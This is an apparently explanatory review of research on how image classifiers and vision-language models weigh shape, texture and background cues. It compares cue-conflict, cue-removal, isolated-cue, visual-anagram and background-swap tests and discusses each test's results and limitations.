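When a vision-language model answers in words, the question also influences its answer. Gavrikov and colleagues showed such models the conflict images, listed the 16 categories as lettered options, and asked which option best described the image. Most scores lay between 52.9% and 73.8%, above ResNet-50 and well below people. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored lower, at 47.9%, and refused to answer for about a tenth of the images. Using a larger language model did not consistently raise the score.

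Systems that combine an image encoder, often CLIP, with a language model scored from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher than their encoders alone, so the language model does not merely pass on the encoder's choice. In the three systems that allowed a closer look, the model placed almost all of its confidence in one option. For one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the top two options in only 17.7% of cases. The encoder apparently supplies both cues, and the language model suppresses one.

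The researchers next replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same request for texture. Asking for shape often made little difference, while asking for texture usually had a larger effect. They also had a language model write new prompts and revise them based on the resulting scores. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68.3% with the neutral question, and other prompts moved it as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in how often the model recognised one of the cues. The search used the same images as the test, so the results show that prompts can shift the preference, but not how well these prompts would work on other images.

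Changing the picture had a larger effect. Strong random noise raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's score from 59.2% to as much as 89.5%, though Gavrikov and colleagues warn that such changes greatly reduce accuracy.

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found an even greater dependence on wording with a different pair of cues. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, they showed models colour words printed in another colour, such as "red" in blue ink. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, named the ink colour correctly in 60.0% of conflicting images when the prompt just asked for it, but in 31.1% when a longer prompt told it to ignore the word. Across other wordings, the figure ranged from 24% to 97%. Reports of a vision-language model's shape-bias score should therefore always include the prompt. These 2026 experiments used research networks and openly available models,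 so they don't establish what the leading commercial systems would score.

### Whether the test images favour texture

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the originally white background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022) argue in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* that this imbalance produces much of classifiers' apparent preference for texture.

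The researchers began with artificial pictures that each combined two of ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. They trained small CNNs on some combinations, then tested the networks on pictures whose two features indicated different classes. The networks tended to classify each picture by whichever feature covered more pixels. When the researchers made the large features small and the small ones large, the preferences reversed, and no type of feature had an advantage apart from its size.

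They then returned to the images of Geirhos and colleagues and ran a single, unchanged ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on altered versions of them. The shares of shape, texture and other decisions below follow from the shape bias and the proportion of images on which the network chose either shape or texture.

| Test images | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conflict images | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21.4% |
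| Landscape behind the object | 32% | 26% | 41% | 55.2% |
| White behind the object | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at half size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 87.7% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89.1% |

Making the background white was enough to switch a network's preference from texture to shape. When the researchers gradually faded in the textured background, the preference for texture rose linearly with the background's visibility.

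Shrinking the object is meant to reduce the amount of texture relative to outline. A square object 100 pixels wide has 10,000 pixels of texture and 400 pixels of outline, or 25 pixels of texture for each pixel of outline. At 50 pixels wide, it has 2,500 pixels of texture and 200 of outline, so the ratio halves. The preference for texture fell as the object shrank. But the network made fewer shape decisions at quarter size than at half size, and the shape score rose only because texture decisions fell faster.

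These changes affect more than the area of texture. Wolff and Wolff note that a white background also makes the outline stand out. Shrinking a picture also removes fine detail, which was enough to raise the score in the blurring experiment. Their results show that the score depends heavily on how the images present each cue, but they don't separate the effect of area from these other changes.

Geirhos and colleagues had run a similar check by filling an object's outline with a texture and placing it on a white background. The CNNs still preferred texture in these images, but less strongly. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, such as the edge of a cat's leg against its body, which style transfer keeps but a filled silhouette loses.

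Unequal cues can't account for the whole gap between people and CNNs, because people saw the same texture-heavy images and still chose shape 95.9% of the time. Wolff and Wolff expect the gap to narrow with better-balanced images, but they did not test people on theirs. The 22% figure for ResNet-50 is best read as its preference on one set of images, not as a fixed property of the network.

### Preference is not reliance

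A conflict test can establish a model's preference, meaning which cue it follows when shape and texture disagree. Because the researchers set both cues themselves, they can interpret a change in the model's answer causally, which they can't do with ordinary test accuracy. But the two cues usually agree in ordinary photographs, and the test does not measure reliance, meaning how well the model would do if one cue were missing.

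As an invented example, suppose two networks both have a shape bias of 20% and classify 90% of normal photographs correctly. Removing the texture lowers one network's accuracy to 85% and the other's to 30%. Only the first can fall back on shape, but the conflict test gives both the same score. Hermann and colleagues found shape information inside networks that prefer texture, which makes such a fallback possible but doesn't prove that the information would affect the output. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured reliance by suppressing one cue at a time and concluded that *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, the title of their paper.

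## Testing reliance by removing or isolating one cue

Researchers can measure a classifier's reliance on a cue by weakening that cue in ordinary photographs and recording how far accuracy falls. Burgert and colleagues chose this approach because they saw three problems with cue-conflict images. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so a "texture" answer may come from those instead. It also spreads the texture over the background, which gives texture an advantage whose effect Wolff and Wolff had already measured. Finally, participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

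### Removing one cue at a time

The researchers took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways.

- To remove global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To remove local shape, they shuffled a 6 × 6 grid. Each square is then about 37 pixels wide, so this breaks up the object's parts as well as its outline.
- To remove texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. It smooths fur but keeps strong edges fairly sharp.
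- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the photographs for 200 milliseconds each, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. They chose from written category names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear". Twelve networks classified the same images. The table gives retained accuracy, the accuracy on the altered photographs divided by the accuracy on the originals.

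| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

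Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not texture. A newer training method, which runs longer and alters the training images more heavily, more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 retained without local shape, so they attribute much of the loss to training rather than architecture. CLIP came closest to people on every alteration except colour removal, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

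A ResNet-50 also depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It depended unusually little on local shape for classes such as corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall. Across all classes, it retained on average 24% of its accuracy when the researchers shuffled the 6 × 6 grid and 62% when they filtered out texture. The 62% is well below the 79.5% for the 16 broad categories, probably because a network needs the texture of fur to tell one terrier from another but not to tell a dog from a truck.

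### Whether the two drops are comparable

The conclusion depends on comparing the damage from shuffling and filtering, but the two alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues scored both alterations on the 800 photographs. Their texture score combines local variation in brightness with the share of fine detail, and their shape score measures how well edges and brightness gradients match the original. An unaltered photograph scores 100% on each.

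| Alteration | Texture score left | Shape score left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Shuffled 6 × 6 grid | 100% | 18% |

The filter leaves about half of the texture score, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape score, so a network that relied equally on both cues could easily lose more from shuffling.

Comparing 52% with 18% doesn't correct for this either, because the two scores measure different things. The shape score compares edges at the same pixel positions. When Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) moved a photograph five pixels sideways in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, its shape score dropped sharply, although the object looked the same.

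Shuffling also adds edges where the squares meet. To test the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied only the grid lines from a shuffled photograph onto the intact one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54.0% on photographs with the lines and 6.9% on shuffled ones. The lines therefore account for much of the drop, but not all of it. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, scored 91.1% with the lines and 34.7% after shuffling, so part of the standard ResNet-50's apparent need for local shape is sensitivity to these added edges.

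The researchers also mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. These probably contain several cues to the right label, so a network can lose one and still answer correctly, which makes mild alterations look more harmless than they would on a random sample. A smaller problem is that they counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the category a probability above 50%. When they accepted the top category instead, the standard ResNet-50's local-shape figure rose from 27.6% to 36.1%, but the ranking didn't change.

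Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Shape, texture and colour depend on each other, so no alteration removes only one of them or removes it completely. Their human experiment used brief exposures and few categories. Some networks had also trained on alterations similar to the tests, which could affect the paper's claim about newer training. CutMix, a common training technique, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, so the network sees many blocks with abrupt edges during training. According to the training settings they list, four of their eight CNNs used CutMix. These retained 44% to 65% of their accuracy without local shape, while the other four retained 22% to 42%. The networks also differ in other ways, but training on pasted blocks could account for some of the improvement.

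Jiang and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of damage in the same way. They described each picture with handcrafted measurements of its detail at several scales, so that no trained network would influence the result. They then found the directions in which the 16 categories differ most in unaltered pictures, and placed the altered pictures in the same space.

separability J = spread between category averages / spread within categories

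degradation = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

The researchers blurred pictures to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape, each at many strengths. They compared blurring with warping where the two caused similar degradation, measured as the fractional drop in J. For example, if J is 4 for the originals and 3 for a blurred set (invented figures), the degradation is 0.25. All five CNNs they tested retained less accuracy under blurring than under warping. This suggests that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the earlier conclusion.

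Besides matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues replaced the bilateral filter with a Gaussian blur, which removes more of the edges, and replaced shuffling with a smooth warp. In a first run without matching, which used a single strength for each alteration, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy to blurring than to warping. ResNet-50, for example, retained 64.1% of its accuracy on blurred pictures and 72.3% on warped ones. The new alterations may therefore have produced much of the reversal. Jiang and colleagues accept that their finding holds only for these alterations, networks, pictures and measurements.

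The evidence doesn't settle whether ImageNet-trained CNNs rely more on shape or on texture. The two groups do agree that ResNet-50 loses substantial accuracy when either cue is weakened, that removing colour reduces accuracy the least, and that transformers generally hold up better than CNNs.

### Photographs, medical images and aerial images

These alterations work on any kind of image, unlike style transfer. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images.

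On photographs, shuffling hurt performance far more than the other changes did. Removing colour caused a large drop on most of the medical collections, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which had no colour to remove. The networks for aerial images depended most on texture, and less on local shape than the networks for photographs did. Farmland and housing have no characteristic outline from above, so texture is probably a legitimate cue there.

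Training history explains some of these differences. Most of the photograph networks started from ImageNet weights, while the medical and aerial ones started from scratch. When the researchers also started the aerial networks from ImageNet weights, removing texture or colour hurt performance up to 20% less, and removing shape hurt it up to 7% more. The overall pattern stayed broadly the same.

### Showing one cue alone

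Another approach is to show a model a single cue and measure how well it recognises the object, which is called its sensitivity to that cue. A model can be sensitive to a cue without relying on it, just as a person who knows a friend's voice may still go by the face when both are available.

Kim and colleagues built a test of this kind called REFINED-BIAS. To make the shape images, software cut out the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make the texture images, it cropped patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranged them. The set contains 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglass and iPod, have only shape images, and the other ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, have only texture images.

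The researchers recruited 88 people to check that the cues were recognisable. The 66 who saw the new images identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. The other 22 tried to name both cues in cue-conflict images, and identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Many conflict images evidently contain a texture that people can't identify either.

The score uses the position of the correct label when the model ranks all its labels from most to least likely:

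sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label)

Say a model ranks the correct label first, second and tenth on three shape images. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.53. Ordinary accuracy would be 0.33 and would treat the second and tenth places as equally wrong. If the ranks on three texture images are first, first and fifth, texture sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 1/5) / 3 = 0.73. Kim and colleagues then define

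texture preference = texture sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

which here is 0.73 / (0.53 + 0.73) = 0.58.

They report a texture preference of 0.49 for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. The sensitivities in their appendix, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50. By either figure, the network recognises the two kinds of image about equally well. The test also gives sensible results for BagNets, CNNs that can combine information only within small patches. The BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide had a texture sensitivity of 0.72 and a shape sensitivity of 0.05.

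The two tests' results differ most for adversarial training, in which a network trains on pictures with tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. On cue-conflict images, a ResNet-50 trained against the largest changes of one type had a shape bias of 73.8%, compared with 22.2% for the ordinary version. On the isolated cues, it was less sensitive than the ordinary network to both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57). Across twelve such networks, Kim and colleagues found no significant change in preference. Adversarial training therefore raised the network's shape bias without making it better at recognising shapes, probably because it responds less to fine detail. Wolff and colleagues cite earlier findings that more robust networks rely more on coarse detail, and their own blurring experiment shows that losing fine detail is enough to raise shape bias.

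### Whether isolated cues reveal what a model uses

Kim and colleagues argue that their test still measures preference, and does so more cleanly, because a model can't prefer a cue that it fails to recognise. That is a good reason to measure sensitivity first, but sensitivity doesn't measure preference, because only a test with both cues present can show how they interact. Suppose a network recognises a cheetah equally well from its contours and from its spots, but uses the spots whenever the two conflict. Its equal sensitivities would give a texture preference of 0.5, while a conflict test would show that it always classifies by texture.

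The test also never compares the shape and texture of the same class. A preference of 0.5 means a network recognises drawn hourglasses about as well as patches of strawberry, and a different choice of objects could change the score.

The results depend on which classes are used. Kim and colleagues validated their test by checking that four families of training methods expected to encourage reliance on shape raised the shape preference, and that adversarial training did not. When they repeated the check with less distinctive classes, none of the four increases was statistically significant, and adversarial training had a significant effect. They conclude that the test needs distinctive classes. But they chose in advance which results would count as correct, so agreement with those expectations is weak evidence that the test measures what a network uses.

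The shape images, white contours on black, look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues had already met this problem with line drawings. On average, ImageNet-trained CNNs ranked the correct label first for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. These rates are high enough to be informative, but some of the failures may come from the unfamiliar style. Kim and colleagues add that contours may miss an object's three-dimensional form, and that some trace of shape remained in the textures.

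### Testing whole-object shape

A classifier could score well on contour images by recognising a single part, such as the bulb of an hourglass. So neither a high score on these images nor a high shape bias shows that the classifier uses the arrangement of the object's parts as a whole.

Object-masked stimuli, the conflict images with a white background, can raise a network's shape-bias score without changing the network, so a higher score need not mean that the network has learned to rely more on shape. Wolff and Wolff found that the white background raised ResNet-50's score, and Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, found the same for every model they tested, including CLIP. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested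 86 networks on masked images and found consistent increases. Masking the test images raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

Doshi and colleagues built a test in which a classifier can't use texture to tell two images apart. Each pair of images contains the same 16 square pieces in two arrangements, one showing, for example, a wolf and the other an elephant. They made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At every step, they combined the model's correction for a wolf in the first arrangement with its correction for an elephant in the second, so the same pieces gradually came to form either animal.

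A pair counts as correct only if the network labels both animals correctly. A classifier that ignored the arrangement would give both images the same label, so it would score zero. With nine possible animals, random guessing gets 1 pair in 81 right.

| Network | Pairs correct, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| BagNets (three versions) | 1 to 4 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 17 |
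| DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels | 44 |
| SigLIP, a transformer trained on images with text | 56 |

The best networks scored nearly as well as people who saw each image for 750 milliseconds. SigLIP and the label-trained transformer have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 75.0% and 76.4%, so ordinary accuracy does not reveal the difference between them. ResNet-50 and the label-trained transformer differ by only five pairs, which could easily be chance.

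Rearranging the pieces creates new local patterns where they meet, and a network might recognise the animal from those joins alone. The BagNet results rule this out, because BagNets are good at using local patterns and still failed.

Another experiment on DINOv2 supports the idea that it combines distant parts of the image. The score fell sharply when each patch in the middle layers could exchange information only with patches up to one or two steps away, but changed little when it could exchange information only with more distant patches.

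Training on stylised pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias, but neither raised the anagram score much. *The Shape of Events* (2026) found that shuffling or rotating patches reduced accuracy about as much in a network trained on stylised pictures as in an ordinary one. Yet in the tests by Kim and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary pictures had a shape sensitivity of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for one trained on ordinary pictures alone. These findings are consistent if stylised training helps a network to detect contours and parts but not their overall arrangement.

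The anagrams also have a weakness, because they look like paintings in black on a grey background. SigLIP was trained on a far wider range of pictures than ImageNet contains, so it may do better partly because its training included that style. Testing the same networks on ordinary paintings of the nine animals would help show how much of SigLIP's advantage comes from the style. Doshi and colleagues also note that the generator limits which arrangements they can test.

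### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what might go wrong in use. If a cheap camera will lose fine detail, a developer should remove texture and measure the drop in accuracy. If familiar objects may turn up with unfamiliar surfaces, such as a car with a zebra-print wrap, a conflict test better matches the problem.

| Test | Question it answers | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | Preference: which cue does the model follow when shape and texture disagree? | One cue is stronger in the image, so the model seems to prefer it. |
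| Object-masked conflict images | Preference: does the answer change without texture in the background? | The white background also sharpens the outline, so shape gains an advantage. |
| Removing one cue | Reliance: how much accuracy does the model lose without the cue? | Alterations differ in strength, damage other cues or add artefacts such as seams. |
| Showing one cue alone | Sensitivity: can the model recognise the object from this cue? | The model may recognise a cue that it ignores in ordinary photographs. |
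| Visual anagrams | Sensitivity to the whole object: can the model use the arrangement of the parts? | A model may fail because the painted style is unfamiliar. |

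## Testing reliance on the background

Shape and texture share the same pixels, so every test of one disturbs the other. Researchers can change the background separately by keeping the object and replacing the pixels around it. But cutting out a cow and pasting it onto a beach also leaves jagged edges and perhaps a fringe of grass, and either could change the classifier's output.

### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

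In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a test that controls for this damage. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test pictures each, and called the set ImageNet-9. They used an algorithm to separate each object from its surroundings, removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand, and then made seven altered versions of the set.

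| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From the next class in a fixed order |

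In Only-BG-T, copies of the background cover the object. A neural network used to fill the hole instead might have learned that a hole in a flower should contain an insect.

Mixed-Same is the control. Its pictures go through the same cutting and pasting as those in Mixed-Rand, so both sets should have similar rough edges and leftover fringes. They differ in whether the new background suits the object's class, which gives

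background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Xiao and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet with one trained only on pictures from the nine classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

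The second network relies more on the background's class than the first, although their accuracy falls by similar amounts between the original pictures and Mixed-Rand (19.9 points for the first and 20.7 for the second). In the control, Mixed-Same, the new background comes from the right class. The first network still loses 13.9 points there, while the second loses only 6.4. On Mixed-Next, where every background belongs to a wrong class, the second network scores 71.2%, which is 18.7 points below its score on Mixed-Same.

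The gap can still miss some reliance on the background because the classes are broad. If a network called a speedboat on a motorway a sports car, it would count as correct, since both are vehicles. Small differences between gaps also mean little, because with 4,050 test pictures the standard error of a gap is up to about one point.

It isn't clear why training on all of ImageNet gives a smaller gap. When the researchers trained networks on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, although having to tell terriers from spaniels could force a network to rely on the dog. Adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed the gap. Across the architectures they tested, gaps ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points after training on all of ImageNet and from 12.6 to 22.0 after training on the nine classes. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have smaller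 gaps, but they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone.

Similar composites can serve as training data. Training on Mixed-Rand reduced the background gap to about zero, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 86.0% to 73.2%. Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water, is a common test for training methods. Sauer and Geiger used the background gap to evaluate networks trained on counterfactual images.

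### Worst-case backgrounds and individual pictures

Because an average can hide how badly a particular background misleads a network, Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the network assign the background's class. The most misleading insect background made a ResNet-50 label 52% of non-insect objects "insect". The 87.5% figure depends on how many backgrounds the researchers could try, so it measures vulnerability to a deliberate search, not the error rate to expect in ordinary use.

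They also estimated that about 35% of pictures need their background, meaning that the network classified the original correctly but got the Mixed-Rand version wrong. This estimate doesn't control for the effect of cutting and pasting. The network scored 86.0% on original pictures, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of the drop in accuracy occurred even with backgrounds from the right class. The share of pictures that really need their background is probably well below 35%.

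These results are for networks from 2020 and earlier. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that a large version of CLIP scores 91.9% on Mixed-Rand. They give no Mixed-Same score, but because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the gap between the two scores is at most 8.1 points.

### Measuring how far a background is from the object

ImageNet-9 can't show whether a classifier has more trouble recognizing a dog in a television studio than in a forest where a wolf might appear. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, built the ImageNet-OOC1k dataset to measure this. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with a neural network and checked each result by eye. They also cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes, which gives about 14 million possible pairs of object and background.

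To measure distance, they used the final layer of a trained classifier, which holds a list of weights for every class. Classes that the network finds similar tend to have similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two classes, then

distance = 1 − cosine(u, v)

where the cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. For the invented lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the distance 0.4. The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked all the classes by their distance from the object that had originally been there.

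They pasted objects onto 260 of the backgrounds at random positions, producing 953,862 pictures, and tested 35 models on them, including CNNs, vision transformers and one version of CLIP. Accuracy fell with distance for every model, dropping by 9 to 19 points from the 25 nearest classes to the 25 farthest and averaging a 14.5-point drop. Every picture in this comparison is a composite, so pasting alone can't explain the trend.

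The drop could still arise if the objects at greater distances happened to be smaller or harder to recognise. Bersch and colleagues measured 18 properties of the composites, such as object size and the complexity of the outline, and none correlated with distance rank more strongly than 0.027. They then adjusted for placement, size and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out. The average drop shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points, so roughly a third of the original drop seems to come from which objects appear at which distances. Adjusting for visible edges around the objects, on a separate sample, made almost no further difference.

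Contrary to the average trend, accuracy tended to rise with distance for 76 of the 260 backgrounds. These were more often places such as rooms and streets, while the backgrounds with the steepest falls were mostly natural scenes. The researchers suggest that people's surroundings may suit a wider range of objects, but they haven't tested this.

### What a background reveals by itself

Six representative models named the missing object correctly in an average of 13.3% of the empty scenes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with 2.9% if the labels were shuffled between backgrounds. Some of the correct answers might come from traces of the object that remained after the filling and inspection.

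The same models lost 12 to 16 points when the object appeared on a plain black, plain white or random-noise background instead of in its original photograph. They still recognised most objects without any scene, but the scene helped. Whether that help is legitimate depends on the task, as with fungi in woodland.

### Whether the distance measure is circular

Eight of the classifiers that Bersch and colleagues tested had also been used to define distance, so the result could be circular. To check, they compared these eight with models that had not contributed. The eight lost 15.4 points on average, six related models lost 17.2, and 21 models from other families lost 13.3. Models also did not generally lose more when the distances came from their own final layer. ResNet-101 lost 24.3 points on its own distances and 10.9 on the others, but its distances also produced an average drop of 20.5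 points in the other 34 models, so the large drop was not specific to ResNet-101.

They also derived new distances from DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE, three networks trained without labels. They kept each network fixed and trained one final layer to tell the ImageNet classes apart. Alternatively, they skipped this layer and measured how similar example photographs of two classes were.

| Source of the distances | Drop from nearest to farthest |
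|---|---|
| Ten original classifiers | 14.5 points |
| DINOv1 with a trained final layer | 8.1 points |
| DINOv2 with a trained final layer | 10.2 points |
| MAE with a trained final layer | 12.5 points |
| DINOv2, closest match between photographs | Rise of 2.2 points |

The decline therefore isn't limited to the original ten classifiers, but it does depend on using distances from a layer trained to separate classes. When distances were based on photographs or WordNet, accuracy fell and then recovered. The paper's title refers to "semantic distance", but the finding concerns classes that are far apart for a classifier, which may not be the ones a person would call unrelated. Nobody has compared these distances with human judgements.

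### Objects that a network finds and then loses

A misleading background could prevent a network from detecting the object, or it could outweigh the object in the final label. Bersch and colleagues examined this in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which uses 196 image patches and a summary token, an extra position that gathers information from the patches and produces the label. They also applied the final classifier to every patch, so each patch had its own label.

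A picture counted as "found but lost" if at least 20 patches had the right label but the network's answer was wrong. The network classified 57.2% of 75,000 composites correctly. Another 14.1% were found but lost, which was a third of all errors. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was among the network's top five, usually in second place. For the remaining errors, in which few or no patches had the right label, the correct class was in the top five in only 37% of cases.

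Evidence for the object was therefore often available but did not determine the answer. This doesn't explain most of the effect of distance, though. As backgrounds became less suitable, the share of errors with such evidence changed only modestly, and most of the drop in accuracy came from cases with little sign of the object. Patch labels also locate objects imperfectly, because attention has already mixed information between patches by the late layers.

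To see whether the lost objects could be recovered, the researchers swapped the network's first and second choices when the two scores were close, the patches for the second choice formed a tighter cluster, and the two classes were not too similar. This corrected 4,705 errors and spoiled 456 right answers, a net gain of 5.7 points. But they had chosen the thresholds using these same pictures. With the thresholds unchanged, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. One of these averages its patches instead of using a summary token, so the problem isn't specific to models that use one.

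### Backgrounds in unaltered photographs

Ordinary photographs have no pasted edges, but nobody has varied their backgrounds independently of everything else. Camera traps offer some control because no photographer frames the animal. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest and reserved nine of the locations for testing on unfamiliar backgrounds. At familiar locations, they trained on even days and tested on odd ones so that seasonal changes in vegetation would not distort the comparison.

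Cropping the pictures to the animal roughly halved the rise in error at new locations, measured in percentage points, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the background. With cropping, the network also no longer has to find the animal, and the box still contains some scenery. In relative terms, the error rose more with cropping (140%) than without it (115%). Besides the differences in lighting and camera type, Santamaria and colleagues, who still used these pictures in 2026, list motion blur, obstructing plants and animals very close to the lens among the difficulties.

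Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, sorted animal photographs by background. Their set, CounterAnimal, contains 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one version of CLIP on the photographs. For each animal, they put the background with the highest accuracy in an easy group and the one with the lowest in a hard group, keeping only animals for which the two differed by more than five points. That version recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Across the whole set, its accuracy was 67.1% on the easy group and 37.0% on the hard group.

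That drop partly results from the selection. If the bears on grass were also farther away or partly turned from the camera, the procedure would still choose grass as the hard background. Drops in other models are better evidence, because the researchers didn't use those models to sort the pictures. Every other version of CLIP they tested also did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly lost less, but the researchers had looked for weaknesses of CLIP, so this doesn't show that ImageNet training generally makes a model less reliant on backgrounds.

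Rubinstein and colleagues tested how much of the drop comes from the background by covering the background with grey and cropping to the animal. If the background were the only difference between the groups, the drop should have disappeared. For a large CLIP, the drop shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half remained. Their software used the correct label to help pick out the animal, which no real system could do, but a method without this help still left a drop of 8.8 points. They also tested a version of CLIP that receives the animal's outline as an extra input, and its drop shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because the background stays visible.

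*Concept Regions Matter* makes a related objection, that sorting pictures by accuracy confuses reliance on the background with difficulty in telling similar animals apart. It instead proposes a dataset with controlled variants of each picture. CounterAnimal is still useful for finding backgrounds worth testing, but a developer should then swap those backgrounds while keeping the animal the same.

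### Whether larger models or more data help

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 openly available models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each car appears in front of a city or country scene, next to a city or country object such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car, scene and object type form eight groups. The score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model is least accurate.

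Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with the UrbanCars score. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.) For the amount of training data, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.41. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to worst-group accuracy, since three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

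Bigger models tend to differ in other ways too, so the researchers also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image network changed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them. On UrbanCars, it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. The even split suggests that the effect of size here is unpredictable rather than reliably harmful.

UrbanCars combines two misleading cues, however, and the results look different when the background is the only one that conflicts with the car.

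| What conflicts with the car | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

When only the background conflicted, larger models did better almost as consistently as with no conflict. The correlation between model size and performance weakened mainly when the second object conflicted. So the headline result, that scale does not help, applies poorly when only the background conflicts. This fits the CounterAnimal results, where larger models lost less. Among CLIP models trained on the same two billion image-text pairs, the drop shrank from 20.0 points for a small image network to 10.6 for the largest.

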